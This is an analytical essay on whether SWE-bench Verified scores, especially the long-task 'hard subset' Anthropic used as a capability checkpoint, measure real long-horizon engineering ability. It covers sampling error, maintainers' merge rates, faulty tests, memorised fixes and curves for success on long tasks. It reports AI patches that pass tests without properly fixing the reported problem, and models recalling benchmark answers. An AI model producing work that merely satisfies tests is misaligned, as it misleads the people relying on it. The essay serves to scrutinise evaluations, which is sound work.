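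Anthropic reports its tests of each new model in a system card. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it used two tests for the checkpoint. One was a single METR task, in which the model writes an efficient program to find near-duplicate lines in a file. To pass, a model had to write a sufficiently accurate program in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 did so in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed, and Anthropic declared the test saturated.

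The other test used the SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take more than an hour, which Anthropic calls the hard subset. The pass mark was an average success rate above 50% over 10 runs. By September 2025 this was the only test left for the checkpoint.

The table gives every result Anthropic reported for the models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the number of long tasks the same models solved in Vals AI's tests.

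| Model | Date of the system card | Anthropic's average | Share solved | Vals AI (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 (in the card for Sonnet 4.5) | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 17 |
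| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 22 |

None of these models reached the pass mark, which was 21 of 42 tasks and later 22.5 of 45. The last four results differ by at most 1.3 tasks. Over the same period, Anthropic's reported overall scores rose from 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 to 80.8% for Opus 4.6, a gain of 18 tasks, of which long tasks account for less than one.

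The number of runs isn't entirely clear. An average of 10 runs has at most one decimal place, so Opus 4.6's 21.24 must come from a different number of runs. It fits 25, the number Anthropic used for the overall SWE-bench scores in the Sonnet 4.6 card.

The pass mark mattered less and less to Anthropic's decisions. Sonnet 4.5 missed it by about two tasks, but Anthropic wrote in the model's card that its models were "arguably" already at the checkpoint and that it had met the security standard. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had met all the checkpoint's requirements. It also called most of its automated autonomy tests saturated and said it would probably discontinue them.

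The autonomy section of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview no longer includes the hard subset or the 2-to-8-hour checkpoint. Under a new version of the policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. From its older set of automated research tasks, Anthropic kept only those without a maximum score, because the others no longer separated recent models. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 also omits the hard subset. For that model, Anthropic relied on other tasks and on a comparison with the more capable Mythos 5.

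Anthropic therefore stopped reporting the measure before any reported result had exceeded half of the long tasks, but Mythos Preview almost certainly did solve more than half. Otherwise, to score 93.9% overall, it would have needed to solve at least 447 of the 455 shorter tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 444 of those, the most of any model Vals AI tested. In the same results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 29 long tasks and was the first Claude model clearly above half. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from about the same time as Opus 4.6, had already solved 24.

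### From "over an hour" to "2–8 hours"

Anthropic defined the work in the checkpoint as tasks that would take one of its own entry-level software engineers 2 to 8 hours. A result on these 45 tasks is evidence about the checkpoint only if the tasks resemble that work. Whether they do depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

The checkpoint concerns tasks that take at least two hours, but Anthropic chose tasks labelled as taking more than one. Of the 45 tasks, 42 are labelled 1 to 4 hours, and some of those may take little more than an hour. If these 42 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, half of them take less than two hours. A model could then pass with 23 solved tasks, made up of those 21 and any two others, while failing 22 of the 24 tasks that are long enough for the checkpoint.

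OpenAI's annotators also based the labels on an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. An entry-level engineer would probably be slower, which supports Anthropic's case. METR's contract baseliners took 64 to 93 minutes longer than its maintainers, and adding that delay to a label of 1 to 4 hours gives roughly 2 to 5½ hours. METR's two timings of tasks with this label fall between those times, so the lower part of Anthropic's range is reasonable for many of these tasks when the engineer is new to the code.

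The scores provide much less evidence about work that takes 4 to 8 hours than about shorter work. Only three tasks are labelled over 4 hours, and some or all of them could take longer than 8 hours. A proper test would need far more tasks in the 4 to 8 hour range.

The policy's test is whether a model can "reliably" complete a majority of such tasks, but the pass mark is an average across runs. A model that solved the same 23 of the 45 tasks in every run would have about the same average as one that solved each task about half the time, but only the first reliably completes a majority. The second would solve a given task five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Anthropic published only the averages, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

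The checkpoint also refers to a wide range of software engineering tasks, whereas the hard subset contains only repairs and small features from 12 Python projects. Anthropic lists the subset as a test of whether models can resolve real GitHub issues as a software engineer would, which is narrower than the checkpoint.

Anthropic first used "42 valid tasks", then used 45 in the card for Sonnet 4.5, noting only that it had used 42 in earlier cards. Exactly 42 tasks have the 1-to-4-hour label, so Anthropic may at first have left out the three longest. But the word "valid" suggests that three tasks didn't run properly on its machines, a problem that also affected its overall score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The matching numbers could be a coincidence, and the cards don't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

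The change from 42 to 45 tasks makes progress between the models hard to measure. Opus 4.1 solved 18.4 of 42 tasks (43.8%), and Sonnet 4.5 solved 20.4 of 45 (45.3%). On all 45 tasks, Opus 4.1 would have solved between 18.4 and 21.4, so the higher percentage could reflect anything from an improvement of two tasks to a decline of one.

### How much 45 tasks can settle

These results depend partly on chance. A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and it might have scored higher or lower on a different selection of 45 long tasks.

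Averaging repeated runs reduces the first, the variation between runs. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task, the number solved in a single run would typically vary by about 3.4 tasks in either direction, and the average of 10 runs by about 1.1. The real variation should be smaller, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. If only a third of the tasks had 50% odds and the rest always had the same result, the 10-run average would vary by about 0.6. So Anthropic's averages measure quite precisely how its models do on these particular tasks, although a gap as small as Sonnet 4.6's, 0.8 below the pass mark, could still be luck.

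The checkpoint is about a whole class of work, and the 45 tasks are at best a sample of it. More runs on the same tasks don't reduce the uncertainty this creates. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a result like this runs from about 33% to 61%, so the model might solve anywhere from a third to three fifths of all such tasks. Even for Sonnet 4, which has the lowest result in Anthropic's series, the interval runs from 24% to 52%. None of the reported results can therefore establish that a model was below 50% on long tasks in general.

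Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 380 long tasks, roughly as many as OpenAI had before its screening.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. They are calculated as if the tasks were independent, but tasks from the same project resemble one another. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because the selection affects both scores.

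A model has to solve at least 29 of the 45 tasks for us to be reasonably confident that it would solve more than half of all such tasks. A model with a true rate of 50% would do that well less than 4% of the time. Opus 4.7 solved exactly 29 in the results from Vals AI. The sample is large enough to be useful for the strongest models. Fable 5 solved 42, which gives a confidence interval of about 82% to 98%, well above 50%.

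The benchmark has only three tasks labelled over 4 hours, which is far too few to show that a model can solve such tasks reliably. A model that solves only 37% of such tasks would still solve all three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it solves at least 90% of them, a model would need to solve 29 tasks without a failure.

We can learn little from results on the three tasks labelled over 4 hours. In tests by Vals AI, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% overall but solved none of the three. Mistral Large 3 scored 41.4% and solved one, although it solved only two of the 42 tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours. Eight models solved all three, but their 24 successes cover only three different tasks.

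### Failing the subset and passing it

Anthropic used tests of this kind mainly to rule out abilities. It explains that a model that failed its automated research tasks lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up AI research significantly. Similarly, a model that can't complete most of the well-described repairs in the hard subset is unlikely to manage a wide range of longer work with vaguer instructions.

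This works only if a model with the ability would have passed, which is doubtful for two reasons. Tests that reject good solutions could lower a capable model's score, and the scaffold also affects scores. Anthropic refined its prompts by studying the models' failures, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 20.4 long tasks on average in Anthropic's tests but only 13 in the minimal scaffold used by Vals AI. GPT-5.5 would have met Anthropic's pass mark in that minimal scaffold, where it solved 23 of the 45 tasks, but not in OpenAI's Codex, where it solved 22, or in a scaffold called Factory, where it solved 20.

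METR's measurements suggest that a model could fail to reach 22.5 on the hard subset and still be able to do work of 2 to 8 hours, at least on other tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could do about half of METR's tasks of that length. Its horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but it solved only a quarter of a task more on the hard subset.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), found it suspicious that both Opus models had ended up just under the mark. He objected mainly to the survey of 16 employees that took the place of the automated tests. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a higher threshold than the checkpoint. Five employees at first said that the model could replace such a researcher, either already or probably within three months, but all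 five withdrew or qualified this when the company contacted them. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was wrong to ask whether replacement was more likely than not, because an employee who thought there was a 10% chance would answer no without having ruled it out.

Passing the subset removes a reason to think that a model can't do longer work, but it doesn't show that the model can. A model without the ability might also pass, either by solving mostly the shorter half of the tasks or because it saw the fixes in training. For one of its own sets of research tasks, Anthropic explicitly treated a score below the threshold as ruling out the ability, but a score above it as a reason for closer scrutiny.

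Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds on Anthropic's research benchmarks, but Anthropic still concluded that it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The company described the benchmark tasks as short pieces of work that a junior researcher might do on any day, and expected the model to struggle to stay coherent over several weeks or to work well with colleagues. Employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 described a similar gap. According to Anthropic, with some help the model sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in under a day, but it couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity by itself.

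## What passing the tests shows about finished work

The time labels estimate how long an engineer would need to write a fix, but an agent gets credit once its code passes the hidden tests. A maintainer had also accepted the human fix, and its author had to work it out rather than recall it. Maintainers who reviewed test-passing fixes by AI models from 2024 and 2025 would have merged about 39% of them unchanged, compared with 68% of the original human fixes.

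### Maintainers review the patches

Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain point to research by Wang and colleagues, who found that some patches that pass these tests fail others when the project's whole test suite runs.

METR's March 2026 study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* compared the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest being the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

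The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents.

METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the tests. The remaining 31 match the number of failing patches METR also showed to maintainers to see whether the tests had rejected good work. The main analysis automatically counts a patch that failed the tests as failing review.

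### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is ready, so some rejections may reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, or about 32. METR then divided each model's result by that figure:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a mergeable patch ÷ 0.68

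A model that wrote mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The two gaps together imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. By this calculation, about four in ten passing patches would still fail review after the adjustment. METR puts the share at roughly half.

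The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and 29 at the upper end, so this uncertainty alone can't explain it.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject a third of the human patches affects AI patches in the same proportion. That's hard to check, because a project's standards may have changed since it merged the original patch, and a maintainer may have recognised an old patch and approved it with less scrutiny. Most objections to the human patches seem to have been about final details, since maintainers rated the average one as 90% of the way to a merge. METR therefore also tried a lower threshold, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way to a merge as a success.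 About 85% of the human patches met this threshold, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. Some patches had poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style the project doesn't use. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures were patches that passed the tests but didn't properly fix the reported problem.

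The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher share of patches accepted. It progressed mostly on tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests and its own patch failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

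It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' merge rates was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, a difference that is significant only at the 10% level (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn it reverses. A reanalysis on an online forum found that a flat line predicted the merge rates slightly better than METR's rising one, and took this as a sign that models had stopped improving. Five models, a mix of flagship and mid-range, are too few to support either conclusion.

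METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and all the patches came from a single scaffold.

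Agents do much better on GitHub, where people can choose what to submit and ask for revisions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 24,014 merged pull requests by agents, 71% of its sample. But many of these pull requests are easier to accept than a bug fix. Projects merged 84% of the documentation changes, and only 38% of the new features written by GitHub's Copilot.

Merging code doesn't prove that it works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

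### Mergeable code from 2026 models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and the models that score 95% on SWE-bench Verified are much stronger. As of mid-November 2026, METR's list of research updates, *Notes*, included no repeat of the study with any of these stronger models.

The nearest substitute is FrontierCode. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria for its tasks, which come from their own code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

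One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout the codebase. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so the code would pass a test that compared outputs. But it still fails a blocking requirement, because a later change to the function could send lines of the same warning to different places.

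Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified but scored 51.8% on FrontierCode's 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its best results in October were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores can't be converted into a merge rate for SWE-bench Verified because they come from harder tasks, give partial credit for quality, and rely on a language model to grade some of the criteria. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. But the results make it unlikely that 2026 models have closed the gap between working code and mergeable code in general. *SWE-Gate* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It turns maintainers' review comments into separate tests, and many repairs that passed the functional tests failed them.

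### OpenAI's audit of the tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, saying that many of the tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the answers.

For the first, it audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a particular implementation, such as a function called `get_annotation` in the pylint task. In 26, the tests check for behaviour that the issue never mentions, and the other seven have assorted problems.

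Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's 59.4% is higher partly because it is a share of only the tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500.

Much of the remaining difference comes from which tasks each team examined. Brand and Denain started with the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two systems had solved, the figure rises to 10%. OpenAI's larger pool included tasks that o3 solved in some runs but not others. A faulty test can produce this pattern if the model sometimes happens to choose the function name that the test expects.

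OpenAI's reviewers also found a higher rate of faults within their pool, even though Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. More reviewers per task will notice more problems. Aggarwal and Hu's two language models, which checked every task, flagged 23% of them. The true share is probably well above 5%, but it depends on how low a reasonable solution's chance of passing must be before the test counts as faulty.

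OpenAI described the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. That is hard to reconcile with later scores. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in the results from Vals AI, which leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either many of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought, or the model knew things that the issue doesn't contain. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`, but it also found that models sometimes already knew such details.

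### Remembered fixes

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1 and concluded that it should implement the parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the issue and the fix when given only a task's ID number. This shows that each model had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many answers each had seen. A model that can recite a fix may still work the problem out when asked to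 solve it.

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic checked models' solutions for signs of memorisation. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised that fix, using evidence such as copied comments and ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models was flagged. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which is 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

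Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI examined whether models could recall the answers, while Anthropic examined whether recall explained one model's lead over its predecessors. If two models have memorised equally many fixes, both scores are too high but the lead is still real. However, the auditor would miss a model that had memorised only which file to edit, or that the tests required `edit_only`, and wrote the rest in its own way. Anthropic also found some signs that the models differ in how much they had memorised. As it put flagged tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's held steady, which would fit with the newer model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

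Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how models perform when familiar code looks unfamiliar. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it does. The bug and the tests stayed the same. Four models' solve rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop in the three models for which the researchers tested each change separately. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix, because it could no longer go straight to the right file.

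To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model's pass rate stayed at 17.3%. This supports their case only slightly, because losing about a quarter of its successes, as it had on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant failing only four or five more tasks here.

Memorized fixes may matter more on longer tasks. *BenchChecker* removed every task whose human fix was still present in the project's code at a model's training cutoff, since the model had probably seen it. That left 174 of the 500 tasks for most models. The paper then recalculated the scores of the ten best leaderboard entries as of October 2025. On tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours, success rates fell by at least a fifth, while on shorter tasks they mostly changed by less than a tenth.

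This result is based on few tasks. The top entry had solved 19 of the 42 tasks with that label, and it solved 9 of the 25 that remained. At an unchanged success rate it would have solved about 11, so the difference is about two tasks. The other entries show similar drops, but on nearly the same tasks, so they add little independent evidence. The overall drop also shrank, from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for one from 2025.

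### What this does to the minutes

On a short fix, an engineer often spends most of the time working out what to write. An agent that remembers a four-line fix labelled as taking 15 minutes to 1 hour skips that work but still gets credit for the whole task.

Knowing the project gives a model a smaller advantage than knowing the fix, and it isn't cheating, since maintainers know their code too. But the time estimates assume an engineer who has spent only a few hours in the codebase. A model that has read all of Django and years of discussion about it is closer to a maintainer, so its results on these tasks will overstate how long a task it can handle in a company's private code.

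Unfinished work has a similar effect. If an agent's patch passes the tests but a maintainer sends it back, somebody still has to do part of the work that the label covers. METR used the same labels to calculate the 50% time horizon for its five models twice, once from test results and once from maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
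| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR estimates that the overstatement is roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The factor is so large partly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the 50% time horizon. For example, if β is 1, a drop from 62% to 21% on a 30-minute task corresponds to a drop in the horizon from 50 minutes to 8.

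The exact ratios don't mean much, partly because horizons of 2 minutes are below the shortest length in the data, 3.9 minutes. METR also doesn't mention adjusting these curves for the maintainers' strictness, and without that adjustment even the human patches would reach only 68%. METR is confident that the tests make the horizon look much longer, but it isn't confident about how fast the difference is changing.

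Faulty tests cause the opposite error when they reject good work. To look for this, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found valid patches for only one issue. This result may not contradict OpenAI's audit, though it seems to, because METR did not choose the patches at random and a maintainer can reject a patch for poor quality even if the test it failed was unfair. Maintainers rejected most of the patches that had passed, so they would probably have rejected many of the unfairly failed ones too.

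Unfair tests shorten the measured time horizon of an agent that has to work everything out from the issue. This effect is probably largest on the long tasks, whose tests Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged most often. The same tests can lengthen the measured horizon of an agent that remembers the project's history. If a test requires `edit_only`, a good engineer who has never heard of the parameter fails, while a model that recalls it from the release notes passes. Passing or failing such a task is therefore weak evidence of how long a piece of work the agent can do.

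## The argument from short tasks to long ones

SWE-bench Verified consists almost entirely of short tasks, so anyone who cites its scores as evidence about work that takes days is relying on an inference. It has four premises:

1. The time a task takes a person is a good measure of how difficult it is for an AI agent.
2. An agent's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer.
3. The decline follows the same pattern beyond the lengths that anyone has tested.
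4. Long tasks in real work resemble long tasks in benchmarks.

In software, there is good evidence that human time tracks difficulty and that average success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. There is much less evidence about tasks that take longer than a day or so, or about how closely benchmark tasks resemble real work.

### Human time and difficulty

The best support for using human time comes from METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of them. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that estimate with the human time. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to 30 hours.

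Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a model needs to improve much less to get from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under METR's conversion, most SWE-bench Verified tasks fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Models solve a smaller share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that count as 30 minutes than of the quickest ones, so the weak link between length and difficulty in this range may be specific to METR's tasks. But progress within the range could be poor evidence of progress on longer work.

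Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. Moss (2026) found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a sizeable share of METR's tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks 22 times as long. Allowing for this spread, he estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that in his own analysis, the best models' 80% horizons were about twice METR's figures. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for differences in difficulty.

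The main objection to the premise is that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when comparing different kinds of work. According to METR, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

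One reply is to compare only tasks of the same kind, and only where time and success are clearly related. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Comparing only software tasks doesn't guarantee a clear relationship, though. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. METR has no explanation for this result.

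### Equal hours, different work

Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to make sixteen unrelated half-hour fixes, and eight hours to design and write one new component that saves a program's data. The two jobs can still differ greatly for an agent.

An agent that succeeds at 95% of half-hour fixes will complete about 15 of the 16. It has only a 44% chance of completing all of them, but the project can merge the 15 good ones even if the last one fails.

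A bad start can ruin the whole design. If the agent chooses a file format in the first hour that can't hold half of the program's data, seven hours of careful coding won't save the result. Suppose it chooses a good format half the time and then has a 99% chance of getting through each half hour. Its chance of finishing is:

0.5 × 0.99^16 ≈ 43%

A test of short repairs would miss this agent's main weakness, because in most repairs somebody else has already chosen the design. But the design job is easier for the agent in one way, because it has to learn the relevant code only once, while each of the sixteen fixes may involve a different part of the project.

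Some tasks take people a long time only because they are repetitive. Converting 400 test files to a new format by hand might take a person a week. An agent that has learned the pattern from the first few files, and can check each result with a program, could do the rest with little risk. By contrast, a bug caused by an unexpected interaction between two libraries might take 20 minutes for the one engineer in ten who thinks to check for that interaction. The other nine might never find it. Because METR counts only successful attempts, it would record this as a 20-minute task.

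Two of METR's hardest tasks for models, compared with others of similar length, involve working out a hidden function when every test of a guess is costly.

Making a task harder for people can make it easier for a model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. It gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name as given in the instructions, which didn't quite match the name in the files, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that models don't necessarily fail because of the same things that slow people down.

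Human time is therefore most useful when longer tasks contain more of the same kinds of difficulty than shorter ones. This is roughly true within a set of software repairs, but less true when comparing repairs with designing a new system.

### A constant failure rate

The simplest way to predict success on a long task is to assume that the agent is equally likely to fail in every stretch of it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as an explanation of METR's results. Statisticians call it a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If s is the chance of getting through half an hour of work, measured in human time, the chance of completing n half hours is:

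P(success) = s^n

For an agent with a 95% chance per half hour, an 8-hour task and a 40-hour task give:

0.95^16 ≈ 44% and 0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%

At 99% per half hour, the same tasks give:

0.99^16 ≈ 85% and 0.99^80 ≈ 45%

A gain of four percentage points on half-hour tasks, which would look minor on a leaderboard, raises the chance of completing a 40-hour task from near zero to almost 50%. The 50% time horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life, rises from about 7 hours to 34.

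Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord argues that such a pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many steps and failing any one step meant failing the whole task. His curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He presents the evidence as only suggestive and leaves open whether the pattern would hold for other tasks.

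The calculation depends heavily on the last few points of a benchmark score, which SWE-bench Verified measures badly. Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of the tasks that METR's conversion counts as 30 minutes long. If four in five of its failures were due to faulty tests, its real success rate would be 99%, and the prediction for a 40-hour task would rise from under 2% to 45%. If some of its successes came from memorized fixes, its real rate would be lower than 95%. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, and SWE-bench Verified meets none of these conditions.

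Vals AI published results by time label, which allow a rough check. The table shows each model's predicted success rate on tasks counted as two hours, calculated from its success rate on tasks counted as half an hour using the constant rate.

| Model | Solved, 15 min to 1 hour | Predicted, 1 to 4 hours | Solved, 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 32% | 43% |
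| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 81% | 93% |

All four models did better on the longer tasks than the constant rate predicts. But nobody has timed engineers on the tasks labelled 15 minutes to 1 hour. If those typically take an hour, the prediction for GPT-5 rises to 42%, well above its actual result. Memorised fixes could also have raised the models' scores on the longer tasks.

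### Repaired errors and clustered failures

Assuming a constant failure rate could underestimate success on long tasks if agents notice and correct their mistakes. A corrected error takes up time but doesn't end the attempt. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of half hours but catches and repairs four out of five. Only 1% of half hours then end in failure, so its chance of completing a 40-hour task is 45%, compared with under 2% if it repaired none.

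Models have become better at changing their approach when something fails. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributed 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures mainly to repeating an action that hadn't worked, but only 2 of 32 o1 failures. In another attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, created further errors while trying to move it, and finally fixed the problem by rewriting the whole file.

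However, an agent can repair only the errors it notices. METR found that models struggled when they had no tests or other clear feedback. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, either with a nonsensical answer or without checking the solution. Repair should therefore help most on work like SWE-bench Verified, where the agent can reproduce the bug and run the project's existing tests. It should help less when a poor design causes no visible trouble for weeks.

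People's success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord noted that METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the group included people of different abilities, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

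Differences between tasks have the same effect. Suppose half of an agent's projects carry a 1% risk of failure per half hour and the other half carry a 9% risk. Its average success on half-hour pieces of work is still 95%, but its average success on 40-hour projects is:

(0.99^80 + 0.91^80) ÷ 2 ≈ 22%

That is 13 times the 1.7% that a uniform 5% risk would give, even though the risk within each project is constant. Nearly all of the successes come from the easier projects.

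Agents' failures do cluster in this way. Nguyen and Fithian report that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases. If success depended only on task length and luck, the figure would be about 60%. The smooth decline can still predict what share of a large, varied collection of tasks a model will solve, but it is much less reliable for any particular project. Retrying a failed task also helps less than the average success rate suggests.

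### Other curves for the same data

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate against a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure can change as a task goes on:

P(success) = e^(−(t ÷ λ)^κ)

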